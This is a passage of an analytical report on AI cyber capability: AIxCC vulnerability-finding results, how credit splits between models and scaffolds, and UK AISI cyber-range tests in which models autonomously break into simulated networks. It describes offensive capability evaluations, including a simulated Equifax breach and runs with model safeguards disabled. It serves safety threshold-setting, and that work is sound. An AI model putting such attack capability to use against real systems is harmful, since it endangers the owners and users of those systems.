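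Trail of Bits, a New York security company, designed Buttercup as a fixed workflow. Its engineers divided the job into well-defined steps and used a language model only where traditional tools fell short. To repair a flaw, one agent identified the cause, a second chose a strategy, a third wrote the patch, and a fourth examined any failures. Trail of Bits avoided high-end reasoning models because it believed mid-tier models were good enough for such small steps. Buttercup still read 12.8 billion tokens, about three times as many as Atlantis, and its model bill was the second highest.

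Theori, a security company, built its system, RoboDuck, primarily around AI agents. Models picked out and ranked suspicious places in the code, then tried to trigger and repair each possible flaw. RoboDuck could also submit a patch for a flaw it had not triggered. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), Theori's Tyler Nighswander, who had been on the winning CGC team in 2016, called the new competition "a massive shift" in what he thought possible.

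The other four systems varied widely. One of the smallest teams built FuzzingBrain, using AI to write more than 90% of the code. The system had 23 strategies for prompting models, each in its own short program. Shellphish, also a finalist in CGC, built Artiphishell, whose 53 components covered more techniques than any other entry. BugBuster, from the team 42-b3yond-6ug, searched mostly with conventional fuzzing and program analysis, and used models for supporting tasks such as writing starting inputs for the fuzzers. Lacrosse distributed work among fuzzers and several models, but used the possible bugs flagged by the models to write patches rather than proofs.

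All seven finalists entered systems that combined AI models with conventional tools. None entered a model with only a simple scaffold, or a conventional system with no model, so finding out what the models contributed took separate experiments.

### The scores

Atlantis won by a wide margin, but the margin was much smaller for proofs of vulnerability than for the whole contest:

| Team (system) | Final score | Points from proofs | Proofs accepted | Correct patches | Spending |
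|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (Atlantis) | 392.8 | 79.6 | 43 | 31 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits (Buttercup) | 219.4 | 52.4 | 28 | 19 | $39,600 |
| Theori (RoboDuck) | 210.7 | 54.3 | 34 | 20 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain (FuzzingBrain) | 153.7 | 52.3 | 28 | 14 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish (Artiphishell) | 135.9 | 47.8 | 28 | 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug (BugBuster) | 105.0 | 70.1 | 41 | 3 | $39,800 |
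| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 9.6 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | $7,800 |

BugBuster came sixth with barely a quarter of the winner's score, yet it proved almost as many flaws as Atlantis. It lost most of its points for patches because of a fault in its submission software. Someone who wanted only to find flaws, not repair them, would rank these systems quite differently from how DARPA did. Breakdowns also affected other teams' scores, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a system's methods were weak.

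No team used its whole budget. Even Atlanta spent only about three-quarters of the $135,000 it could have used.

### 54 found, 43 patched, but out of how many?

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, which DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives as 86% and 68%. DARPA first announced the same results as 77% and 61%, before a recount reduced the total number of planted flaws from 70 to 63.

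The main text of that article still wrongly gives 68% as the share of *identified* flaws that the teams patched. The teams patched 43 flaws, which is 80% of the 54 they found and 68% of all 63 planted.

The distinction matters when comparing the final with the semifinal, where the systems found 22 of 59 flaws and patched 15, which is 25% of the total and 68% of those found. The share of found flaws that were patched rose from 68% in the semifinal to 80% in the final. Anyone who took DARPA's sentence literally and did the same calculation for the semifinal would wrongly conclude that the systems had got no better at repairing what they found. The average time to patch a flaw also fell, from two hours to 45 minutes. The final had different software and rules, though, so better systems may not account for the whole improvement.

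The total of 54 is also the combined result of seven systems, none of which had more than 43 accepted proofs. *ATLANTIS* gives Atlanta's result as "43/70", which is unrelated to the 43 flaws that the teams patched between them. Atlanta's 43 proofs seem to include flaws nobody had planted, because the FuzzingBrain team counts six zero-days among its own 28. So the best single system found at most 43 of the 63 planted flaws, or 68%, and a group that ran all seven would have found 86%. The higher figure is also relevant to safety policy, since somebody could run several systems on the same target.

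### The $152 figure

DARPA's article also says the teams spent about $152 per competition task. The slides from the awards ceremony more specifically give this as the cost of a "task success", meaning a successful proof, patch, assessment or bundle. Carney, who managed the program for DARPA, gave total spending as $359,000, including $82,000 on models, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

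At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions of all four kinds after removing duplicates, and some of those were wrong. DARPA's figure probably includes duplicates, which could easily account for the gap, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

That makes $152 too low an estimate of what it costs to find or repair a flaw. Total spending comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws that teams found, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 they patched. These figures are too high, because different teams often paid to find the same flaw and the total also covers their other work. Individual teams' costs are more useful. Theori spent about $1,600 per correct patch and Atlanta about $3,300, including all discovery costs.

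DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people for reporting flaws. But a bounty pays for one new and useful report, while the $152 could be the cost of proving a flaw that had already been proved many times. The figure also leaves out two years of engineering, and the $100,000 of computing and $150,000 of model credits that each finalist received for development, according to *ATLANTIS*. The systems were still cheap to run, but anyone building this capability from scratch would also have to pay for development.

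### Eighteen zero-days or twenty-five

Because the challenges used real software, the systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these in August 2025, six in C and twelve in Java, though maintainers had found and fixed one of the C flaws at about the same time. It credited the teams with 11 patches, all for Java programs. Three patches came without proof that the flaw existed.

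Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct zero-days in ten projects, with patches for 12. Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues explain the difference between their counts. The most likely reason is that DARPA published its number within weeks of the contest, while the organizers were still reporting flaws to maintainers. Zhang and colleagues had the full database and more time to sort out which crashes came from the same flaw, so their count is better. It lowers the share of zero-days that teams patched from 61% to 48%.

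A third count, 27 confirmed real-world flaws, comes from a summary on the news site daily.dev of a review by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The number may reflect still later checks or a different way of counting.

### What neither competition tested

An AIxCC proof only had to make a program crash, raise an error or, in some challenges, run for too long. No system had to take control of the program, get past protections that make crashes hard to exploit, or decide which flaws would be useful to an attacker. CGC required exploits, but for small programs on DECREE. Neither contest required working exploits against widely used software.

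The targets in AIxCC weren't on a defended network either. Teams received the source code, build instructions, and harnesses for the parts worth testing. An attacker often has none of these and has to find out what software a victim runs and how to reach it. Nobody was watching for suspicious activity, and a failed attempt used up only computing time. CGC opponents did change their defenses, but within a game with fixed rules and an interface designed for machines.

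Neither contest therefore included a complete attack. After breaking into one computer, an attacker usually has to steal passwords, move to other machines, avoid detection, and reach something valuable. A system could do very well in AIxCC without being able to do any of this.

The choice of flaws was also narrow. All the scored challenges were in C or Java and already had harnesses, and organizers concentrated on flaws that OSS-Fuzz's tools could detect. AIxCC would mostly have missed a mistake that lets one customer read another's files, because such a mistake may cause no crash or warning. Zhang and colleagues list several other gaps that future contests could fill, including systems that write their own harnesses and systems that attack competitors' patches. They also note that the contest revealed little about open-weight models. Two teams adapted one, but only Atlanta used its version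 in the final, and only to help write patches.

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires both finding and exploiting zero-days. Of the two, AIxCC measured only finding, on software whose source code was available. Its results are good evidence that an engineered system can find flaws in real software without human help, but they don't show that any of the seven systems would have crossed the Critical threshold.

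### From competition entry to usable tool

Finalists had to release their systems as open source to collect their prize money. Four did so on the day of the results and the rest within weeks. Trail of Bits also released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop.

Most of the other systems were published but were not working tools. Chin and colleagues examined all seven systems more than six months later and found them largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. Each depended on cloud services that had been set up for the competition and had since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Users also couldn't easily combine the best fuzzer from one system with the best patching agent from another, because no team had designed its parts to work separately.

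Chin and colleagues built a common platform, OSS-CRS, and moved the three bug-finding parts of Atlantis onto it. This took roughly eight working days. They then ran the ported system on a single machine with 32 processor cores, giving each of eight open-source projects 24 hours and at most $50 of model use. The system found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high severity. By the time the paper came out, maintainers had fixed three and confirmed one, and had not responded about the other six.

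So a system that had needed a small data center could do useful work on one powerful computer, at a model cost of no more than $40 per bug. However, the platform's developers included leading members of Team Atlanta, and someone new to the code might have needed much longer than eight days. The developers also didn't run a plain fuzzer on the same projects for comparison, so much simpler tools might also have found some of the ten bugs.

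Other finalists kept searching too. DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to teams that used their systems on important software, with limits of $10,000 per project and $200,000 per team. By the time the offer ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive. FuzzingBrain's developers report 62 discoveries in 26 projects since the final, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. The two totals may overlap, because FuzzingBrain's team could also compete for the extra prizes.

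*From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) announced that OSS-CRS had joined OpenSSF in April 2026. By then, OSS-CRS had found 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, according to daily.dev's summary of an OpenSSF post. OpenSSF now also hosts FuzzingBrain and has set up a group to develop such systems.

Theori has turned its work into a commercial product, Xint. In September 2026 DARPA chose Xint to look for flaws in messaging apps that the US military uses. The company's press release, *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire, 2026), says that a one-hour scan found three bugs that crashed the Android version of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Signal's maintainers have fixed them. Xint can now also examine compiled programs without their source code, which the CGC machines did but the AIxCC systems didn't have to do.

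These tools will also change as models do. OSS-CRS lets an operator switch a system to a different model without rewriting the system's code, so the software Atlanta built around 2025 models can run with newer ones.

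## How much of the AIxCC result came from the models

Since the AIxCC final, researchers, many from the finalist teams, have tested parts of such systems separately to find out what the models contributed. Their experiments support step 2, the claim that much cyber capability comes from what people build around a model. They also show why nobody can put a single percentage on the model's share.

### Splitting the credit

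Let C(m, s) be the score of model m when s is the rest of the system, including the scaffold, conventional tools and computing budget. C(test) and C(use) are then values of this function, often with the same m but a different s.

*Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides enough values to show the problem. It tests Gondar, a system in which AI agents and a fuzzer exchange inputs to find flaws in Java programs. An early version of Gondar did much of Atlantis's Java work in AIxCC. The benchmark had 54 known flaws, 20 of them from AIxCC challenges, according to Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*.

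They also tested a simple agent that could read the code and try out inputs but had no fuzzer. They told this agent where each flaw was, while Gondar had to work that out. The table shows how many of the 54 flaws each combination proved:

| Model | Simple agent | Gondar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (weaker) | 12 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (stronger) | 16 | 41 |

Going from the weaker model in the simple agent to the stronger model in Gondar adds 29 flaws to the total. If you upgrade the model first, it adds 4 flaws and the better scaffold then adds 25. If you upgrade the scaffold first, it adds 14 and the better model then adds 15. The model therefore accounts for either 14% or 52% of the gain, depending on the order, and neither order is more correct.

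The two upgrades add only 18 flaws when each is made alone. The remaining 11 come from the interaction between them:

C(strong, Gondar) − C(strong, simple) − C(weak, Gondar) + C(weak, simple) = 41 − 16 − 26 + 12 = 11.

If this number were zero, we could separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. A positive number means that improving the model helps more when the scaffold is also better. The Shapley value, game theory's convention for dividing credit in such cases, averages each component's contribution over the possible orders of changing them. It would credit the model with 9.5 flaws and the scaffold with 19.5. That is a reasonable way to split a prize, but it doesn't predict what would happen if someone changed the model.

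Some of the scaffold's gain came from spending more on the model. Running Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about $2,950 in model use, compared with $19 for the simple agent. But more processor time didn't help Jazzer, the fuzzer inside Gondar. It proved 8 flaws without any model, and still proved only 8 when the researchers gave it 33 times as much processor time.

With GPT-5 as its model, Gondar proved 37 flaws, including seven that neither its agents nor the fuzzer Jazzer found alone. For one of these, an agent wrote an input that was nearly right, and the fuzzer's random changes corrected it. Both were necessary, so neither can be credited with finding the flaw on its own.

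### Removing one part at a time

Another way to assign credit is to remove a part and see how much worse the system does. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with the successor to one of the AIxCC finalists, using the 40 planted flaws in C. The full system found 36. Removing five parts, one at a time, reduced the number found by 8, 6, 7, 1 and 17. These losses sum to 39, more than the full system found.

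A fuzzer running in the background produced the proof for 21 of the 36 flaws, but the system missed only one flaw when it was removed. Other parts of the system found nearly all the same flaws, though they took longer. Counting which part finished first would therefore make the fuzzer look like the most important component, while removing it makes it look almost useless. Mayhem's 2016 split between fuzzing and symbolic execution has the same weakness.

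### What fuzzing found without a model

Zhang and colleagues ran the most useful baseline experiment on the whole set of 63 planted flaws, to learn which ones an ordinary technique should have been able to find. They used parallel fuzzing, as all seven finalists had, and ran it for up to six hours on each harness that could reach a planted flaw, with 16 processor cores per harness. They did this three times and counted a flaw as found if any run found it.

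Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws, or 54%. The three runs used 8,906 processor-hours, which would cost about $460 at the cloud price that Fleischer and colleagues use. The competition systems had a harder task because nobody told them which of the 301 harnesses led to a flaw, and they had to keep running without human help. But Zhang and colleagues note that fuzzing might have found more flaws with longer runs, a different fuzzer, or the starting inputs that some teams had collected.

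Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs more often expect structured input such as XML, which random changes tend to break. Several of the Java flaws also made a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. Jazzer's rate on the Gondar benchmark was similarly low, at 8 out of 54.

Six of the competition systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzing baseline missed. Together they found 22 such flaws, 8 in C and 14 in Java. The finalists found 54 planted flaws in all, so plain fuzzing could have found the other 32. The baseline and the competition systems together found 38 of 40 flaws in C and 18 of 23 in Java. The systems' additions were therefore useful in C and essential in Java, and the models' share of the credit would have been different in a contest with a different mix of languages.

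### Were the 22 extra flaws due to the models?

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain over fuzzing to language models. Nearly every team had added models to its fuzzers, while few had improved the fuzzers in other ways. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain were mostly basic fuzzing plus models, and all three found several flaws that fuzzing alone missed.

The kinds of flaw are also evidence that the models contributed. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that showed the systems a code change. A model can read the change, see what might go wrong, and write an input to test it. The obvious alternative is directed fuzzing, a conventional technique that steers a fuzzer toward chosen code. Two teams used it, but in these challenges it found no flaws that teams without it had missed. Triggering other flaws required an input in a complicated format, or one that would still be dangerous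 after the program had decoded it. Models could work out these requirements from the source code.

This is good evidence, but it is circumstantial because nobody ran the same systems with the models switched off. BugBuster is the main reason for caution. It spent only $1,100 on models and still came second in points for proofs of vulnerability. Some of its advantage over the baseline probably came from its additional fuzzers and program analysis.

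A model with basic tools doesn't clearly beat a fuzzer either. Sheng and colleagues gave the 40 C flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.5. They told it which harness to use and let a person guide it for up to two hours per challenge. It found 26 flaws, four fewer than Zhang and colleagues found by fuzzing. FuzzingBrain V2, using models from the same family, found 36, so the models and the rest of the system added 6 flaws to the fuzzer's total, while the fuzzers and the rest of the system added 10 to Claude Code's. Two groups ran these tests under different conditions, so a gap of a few flaws doesn't mean much. FuzzingBrain's developers also built V2 after the contest, so they could have learned from its challenges.

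### Patching depended more on the model

All seven finalists used language models to write patches, so repair has no equivalent of the fuzzing baseline. Zhang and colleagues instead tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended before the competition, in two fairly simple scaffolds, Claude Code and a minimal patching agent taken from Atlantis. Each agent received an input that triggered the flaw, along with the resulting crash report, and had three runs with up to three patches in each.

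Claude Code correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws and the minimal agent patched 31, for a combined total of 36. Model use cost about $120 for Claude Code and $220 for the minimal agent. Atlanta made 31 correct patches in the competition, so Claude Code, which anyone could buy, did slightly better once somebody else had found the flaws. The seven finalists together patched 16 flaws that neither agent could, but missed nine that at least one agent had patched.

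The competition systems were better at avoiding wrong patches. In the competition, 16% of Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers rejected 20 (38%). They rejected 26 of the minimal agent's 57 (46%). Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

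The scaffold may have contributed to this improvement, since the more accurate systems tested patches against several proofs, ran a fuzzer on the patched program, or had a model review its own work. But Atlanta and Trail of Bits also used newer models than the baseline did, and they could choose which patches to submit, with Atlanta submitting 37 in the whole contest. A system that submits only its safest patches will be more accurate without being any better at repair. Theori and FuzzingBrain also had elaborate systems, but 68% of Theori's patches and 77% of FuzzingBrain's were wrong, mostly because they submitted bursts of bad ones on a few challenges.

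Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a later test that varied the model and scaffold more systematically, using ten combinations of five models and four ready-made coding agents on the same 63 flaws. The combinations correctly patched about 36 to 45 flaws. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent, which usually changed the result by only a few patches. Each combination ran only once, so some of the small differences could be chance.

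The four agents were also much alike. Each could search the code, edit it and respond to errors, so this test compared well-equipped scaffolds with each other, as did the coding benchmark that found such a small effect of scaffolds. The result suggests that once a model has the basic tools, more elaborate engineering helps less with patching than with finding flaws in Java. It doesn't show that a model could write good patches without a scaffold.

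### Most of the score gap came from breakdowns

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the difference in the finalists' scores. Team Atlanta kept earning points until the end. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but gained little after the third and fourth of the contest's seven phases, probably because a Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Even Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, failed silently on every challenge from one Java project.

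These faults could be small. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* describes a practice round in which a problem with the length of a filename stopped Buttercup after 3 of 18 challenges. When the team later reproduced the round, Buttercup succeeded on all 18. In terms of C(m, s), a small repair to s greatly changed the result without improving the system's ability to reason about code.

Strategy also affected the scores. Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions, and without such penalties it would have come second instead of third. The planted flaws in Wireshark and two other projects were mostly easy to find by fuzzing, because the organizers meant them to test patching and recognizing duplicates. These flaws appeared in the later phases, so a system that was still running could collect points for fairly easy work.

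This led Zhang and colleagues to conclude that a system that reliably applied their baseline techniques would have placed in the top three. A rough check suggests this is plausible, though it would have been close. Theori came third with 34 accepted proofs and 20 correct patches. The fuzzing baseline found 34 flaws, and the patching agents fixed about half of the flaws they tried, which would give about 17 patches. The real number might be higher, since flaws that are easy to find may also be easier to fix. Wrong patches would matter little, because a system that is right only 54% of the time keeps about 96% of its points under the accuracy rule. But nobody built this system, and it would have had to find the right harnesses and get through the Wireshark challenge.

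The hypothetical entry shows that much of the finalists' more sophisticated engineering added less to their scores than keeping a simple system running would have. It doesn't show that conventional tools outperform models, because a model would write all of the entry's patches.

The contest's rules made reliability unusually important because nobody could restart a system that had crashed. An attacker who notices that a program has run out of disk space can free some up and carry on. Atlanta won by so much mainly because its system was reliable, so its margin is weak evidence of how dangerous the system would be in an attacker's hands.

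### Spending on models, and Theori's claim

A simple comparison seems to favor the models. The more a team spent on them, the higher it finished, with one exception:

| Team | Spending on models | Rank by final score | Rank by points from proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $29,400 | 1 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits | $21,100 | 2 | 4 |
| FuzzingBrain | $12,200 | 4 | 5 |
| Theori | $11,500 | 3 | 3 |
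| Shellphish | $2,900 | 5 | 6 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $1,100 | 6 | 2 |
| Lacrosse | $600 | 7 | 7 |

The rank correlation between model spending and final score is 0.96, where 1 would mean the two rankings are identical. For points from proofs alone, the correlation is 0.54, which is weak evidence with only seven teams. Most of the final score came from patches and bundles, and models wrote the patches, so a link between spending and final score was likely from the start.

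Performance also affected spending. Lacrosse spent little partly because it crashed, which stopped it from buying tokens as well as earning points. Shellphish had set its model budget incorrectly. Spending does not measure how much a design relied on models. Trail of Bits used them only where conventional tools fell short, yet it spent almost twice as much on them as Theori, which used them for nearly everything.

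Theori's Tyler Nighswander told reporters that the team's system "would still function" without its non-AI part, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. This is believable because the design described in Theori (2025) includes a complete route from suspecting a flaw to proving it that needs no fuzzing or symbolic execution. Zhang and colleagues examined all the finalists' code and found agents that wrote proofs in five of the seven systems, although Theori presented its route as unique among the finalists.

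A system that still works without its fuzzers may score much lower, however. RoboDuck's agents passed their failed attempts to its fuzzers, which sometimes crashed the target before the agents did. Theori also says much of the work lay in support code that built each program, ran it, and checked whether an input really caused a crash. None of that code is AI, and the agents couldn't have tested anything without it. Nighswander's claim is best understood as showing that a model-centered system can do without fuzzers and similar tools, not that it can do without a scaffold.

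### The experiment that could separate them

A low score in AIxCC could mean a weak model, a weak scaffold, an outage or a bad decision about what to submit. It's often impossible to tell which from the logs, because teams chose what information to send and the organizers collected it mainly for monitoring and scoring. A high score is more informative, since a system can't prove that dozens of flaws exist unless its methods work, but it still doesn't show which of those methods was responsible.

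The teams also used different models. Atlanta spent $20,000 on Anthropic's models and $6,600 on OpenAI's, although Infosecurity Magazine reported that it mostly combined conventional methods with OpenAI's models. Theori spent most of its model budget on OpenAI, and Trail of Bits spent nearly all of its budget on Anthropic. Each scaffold therefore ran with a single mixture of models that no other scaffold used.

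To separate the models' contribution from the scaffolds', researchers would need to run every scaffold with each of several models, and with no model where possible. They would have to give every system the same targets, budget and time, and run each one several times. They would also have to repair faults unrelated to finding or fixing flaws, and record which part of the system did what. Zhang and colleagues say that moving the systems onto one platform would measure their techniques most accurately, but they considered it too expensive for their study. Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS partly for this purpose, and it tracks each system's model costs so that researchers can compare techniques on equal budgets.

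Testing all seven systems with four choices of model, three times each, would cost about $4.3 million at competition prices, twelve times what the teams spent in the final. Smaller tests are affordable. Sheng and colleagues ran their full system on all 40 C flaws for $1,786, and the most expensive Gondar test cost $3,051. Ideally, someone who didn't build any of the competing systems would run the comparison, because nearly all the current evidence comes from people who did.

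The full experiment would produce a larger version of the Gondar table, which could show which scaffolds help which models and whether the interaction between them is usually positive. It still wouldn't produce a single number for the model's share, because that share would depend on the starting point and the order in which the model and scaffold were upgraded.

### Step 2 after AIxCC

Step 2 holds for finding flaws. Fuzzing found more than half of the planted flaws without a model, and a better scaffold at least doubled what the same model could do in the Gondar experiment. The evidence on patching is weaker and suggests that the model matters more than the scaffold, at least among scaffolds that already have the basic tools.

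Gondar found 15 more flaws with a stronger model, while the simple agent found only 4 more, so the choice of model mattered more with the better scaffold. Step 2 therefore doesn't show that capability lies in the scaffold instead of the model, and anyone worried about powerful scaffolds has a reason to keep watching models too.

The Gondar results show the same problem in cyber as the ABAP example. If the threshold were 30 of the 54 Java flaws, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pass as safe in the simple agent, even though it can reach 41 in Gondar. GLM-5, an open-weight model, reached 35 in Gondar. As with ABAP, testing the models in the better scaffold would have been enough to reveal what they could do.

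Under its "net new" rule, OpenAI tracks only harms that older tools couldn't have caused at the same scale and cost. Applying the rule means measuring a difference, roughly C(m, s) − C(none, s₀), where s₀ is the best system available without frontier AI. For the planted AIxCC flaws, with parallel fuzzing as s₀, the difference is the 22 flaws that only the competition systems found. A stronger conventional baseline would make the difference smaller. A company applying the rule therefore has to test the best conventional tools as carefully as its own model.

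## Whether scaffolding matters less as models improve

The AIxCC finalists built their systems around models from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a lot since then. A much stronger model might gain even more from the engineering than those models did, or it might make the engineering unnecessary, in which case the gap between C(test) and C(use) would close by itself.

### Substitution and complementarity

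Under *substitution*, stronger models do unaided what earlier ones needed engineering for. "Unaided" still means inside a scaffold, but a plain one with standard tools and a way to run commands. Under *complementarity*, the same engineering adds as much to a stronger model as to a weaker one, or more. If G(m) is what an elaborate scaffold adds to model m,

G(m) = C(m, elaborate) − C(m, plain),

then substitution predicts that G falls as models improve, and complementarity predicts that it stays level or rises. In the Gondar experiment, G was 14 flaws for the weaker model and 25 for the stronger one, which fits complementarity.

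If better models substitute for scaffolding, evaluators could see most of what the newest model can do with a plain scaffold, and thresholds on models would become more reliable with each generation. An attacker who obtained the model would also no longer need a team of engineers. If better models complement scaffolding, evaluators have to keep up with the best scaffolds available, and existing systems become more capable as soon as someone switches them to a new model.

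### Why the gain can rise and then fall

The two hypotheses are hard to tell apart in practice, because no success rate can go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose that an elaborate scaffold always multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 20, and that each new generation of models multiplies them by 8. These numbers are invented. If the first generation succeeds once for every 50 failures in the plain scaffold, the results are:

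| Generation | Plain scaffold | Elaborate scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 29% | 27 |
| 2 | 14% | 76% | 62 |
| 3 | 56% | 96% | 40 |
| 4 | 91% | 99.5% | 8 |

The scaffold has the same effect on the odds in every row. But a researcher who compared only the first two generations would report that scaffolding matters more as models improve (complementarity), while one who compared only the last two would report that it matters less (substitution).

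Comparing odds instead of percentage points avoids this problem. In the Gondar experiment, the elaborate scaffold multiplied the weaker model's odds by 3.3 and the stronger model's by 7.5, so its greater benefit to the stronger model doesn't come from the choice of scale. However, the two models were a smaller and a larger version of Gemini 2.5, and they may not differ in the same way as an old model and a new one.

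A plain test is most misleading for the second generation, which succeeds 14% of the time in one scaffold and 76% in the other. Capability thresholds are supposed to catch a model at about this stage, when it is starting to succeed at something dangerous.

### Networks that once needed a toolkit

The clearest case of better models substituting for scaffolding involves Incalmo, a scaffold that at first made a very large difference. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could break into simulated company networks of 22 to 50 computers. The scaffold lets the model choose the next broad task and leaves the details to conventional programs written with expert knowledge. There were five attempts per network, and an attempt succeeded if it reached at least one valuable target within 75 minutes.

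Incalmo, using Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded at least once in 37 of 40 networks. The same model succeeded in only 3 when it had to type its own commands, even with a prompt that an expert had helped write. Incalmo succeeded on all five attempts in 28 networks, while the plainer scaffold did so in none. The standard for success was generous, though, and Incalmo reached every valuable target in only 9 networks.

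Most of the gain came from the broad tasks. When the researchers replaced them with 19 smaller ready-made actions, none of the ten models tested succeeded in any of ten networks. Caldera, a conventional attack simulator with more than 1,000 actions and no language model, also made little progress on the same networks.

The same researchers designed the Incalmo scaffold and the networks, which may have given Incalmo an advantage. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the study, acknowledged in its account of an earlier version that some of the tools were made with these scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new tools. The networks also had no defenders, and every attack relied on known flaws.

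In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could succeed in a minority of such networks using only standard open-source tools. In one of them, a simulation of the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, it obtained all the simulated personal data. Claude Sonnet 3.5, with the same tools, had stopped before it found anything to attack. The older model could get further with Incalmo because the toolkit supplied security knowledge that it lacked and Sonnet 4.5 had.

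On one kind of task, then, the better model partly replaces the toolkit. Without the toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in "a minority" of networks, which means less than half, whereas the older Sonnet 4 succeeded in 37 of 40 with it. If the networks were comparable, and if Sonnet 4.5 would do at least as well with the toolkit, Incalmo, as Sonnet 4 did, the toolkit would still add more than 40 percentage points, compared with 85 for Sonnet 4. Some of that decline was unavoidable, because Sonnet 4 with the toolkit had failed in only three networks, so a better model could improve on its result by three at most.

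### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best public record of how successive models perform on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. Its range The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

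A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

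AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately included way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while Sol failed every time.

| Model | Range | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 (16 of 32 steps on average) |
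| Claude Mythos Preview, first test | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts each, chance could easily explain the difference between 3 and 6 successes, but it can't plausibly explain the difference between Sol and the Astra models. Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber abilities, also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra on long attack scenarios, and from 17% to 39% on hard tasks involving real software and hardware. Neither model solved any of the hardest tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges at least once, although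 Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol had solved all 22 medium and hard ones. Both models score too close to the maximum for these challenges to rank them.

### What AISI held constant

AISI made the ranges easier than many real networks. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody monitored them or responded, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords but started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and cut off internet access.

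An active defender could greatly reduce attackers' success. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that an automated defender cut it to between 0% and 55%, depending on the network. The company sells AI security products, so this is weak evidence for the size of the effect. But changing the network during an attack would plausibly hinder a model that has to plan many steps ahead.

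For The Last Ones, AISI gave Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the same budget of ten runs with up to 100 million tokens per run. Some older models had fewer runs at that token limit, and the oldest had only 10 million tokens. For Zero Energy, Thesis9 gives the models' costs but not their token limits or scaffold. It also reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Sol's failures therefore show only that it failed under the conditions AISI tested, even though EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls it "the control model".

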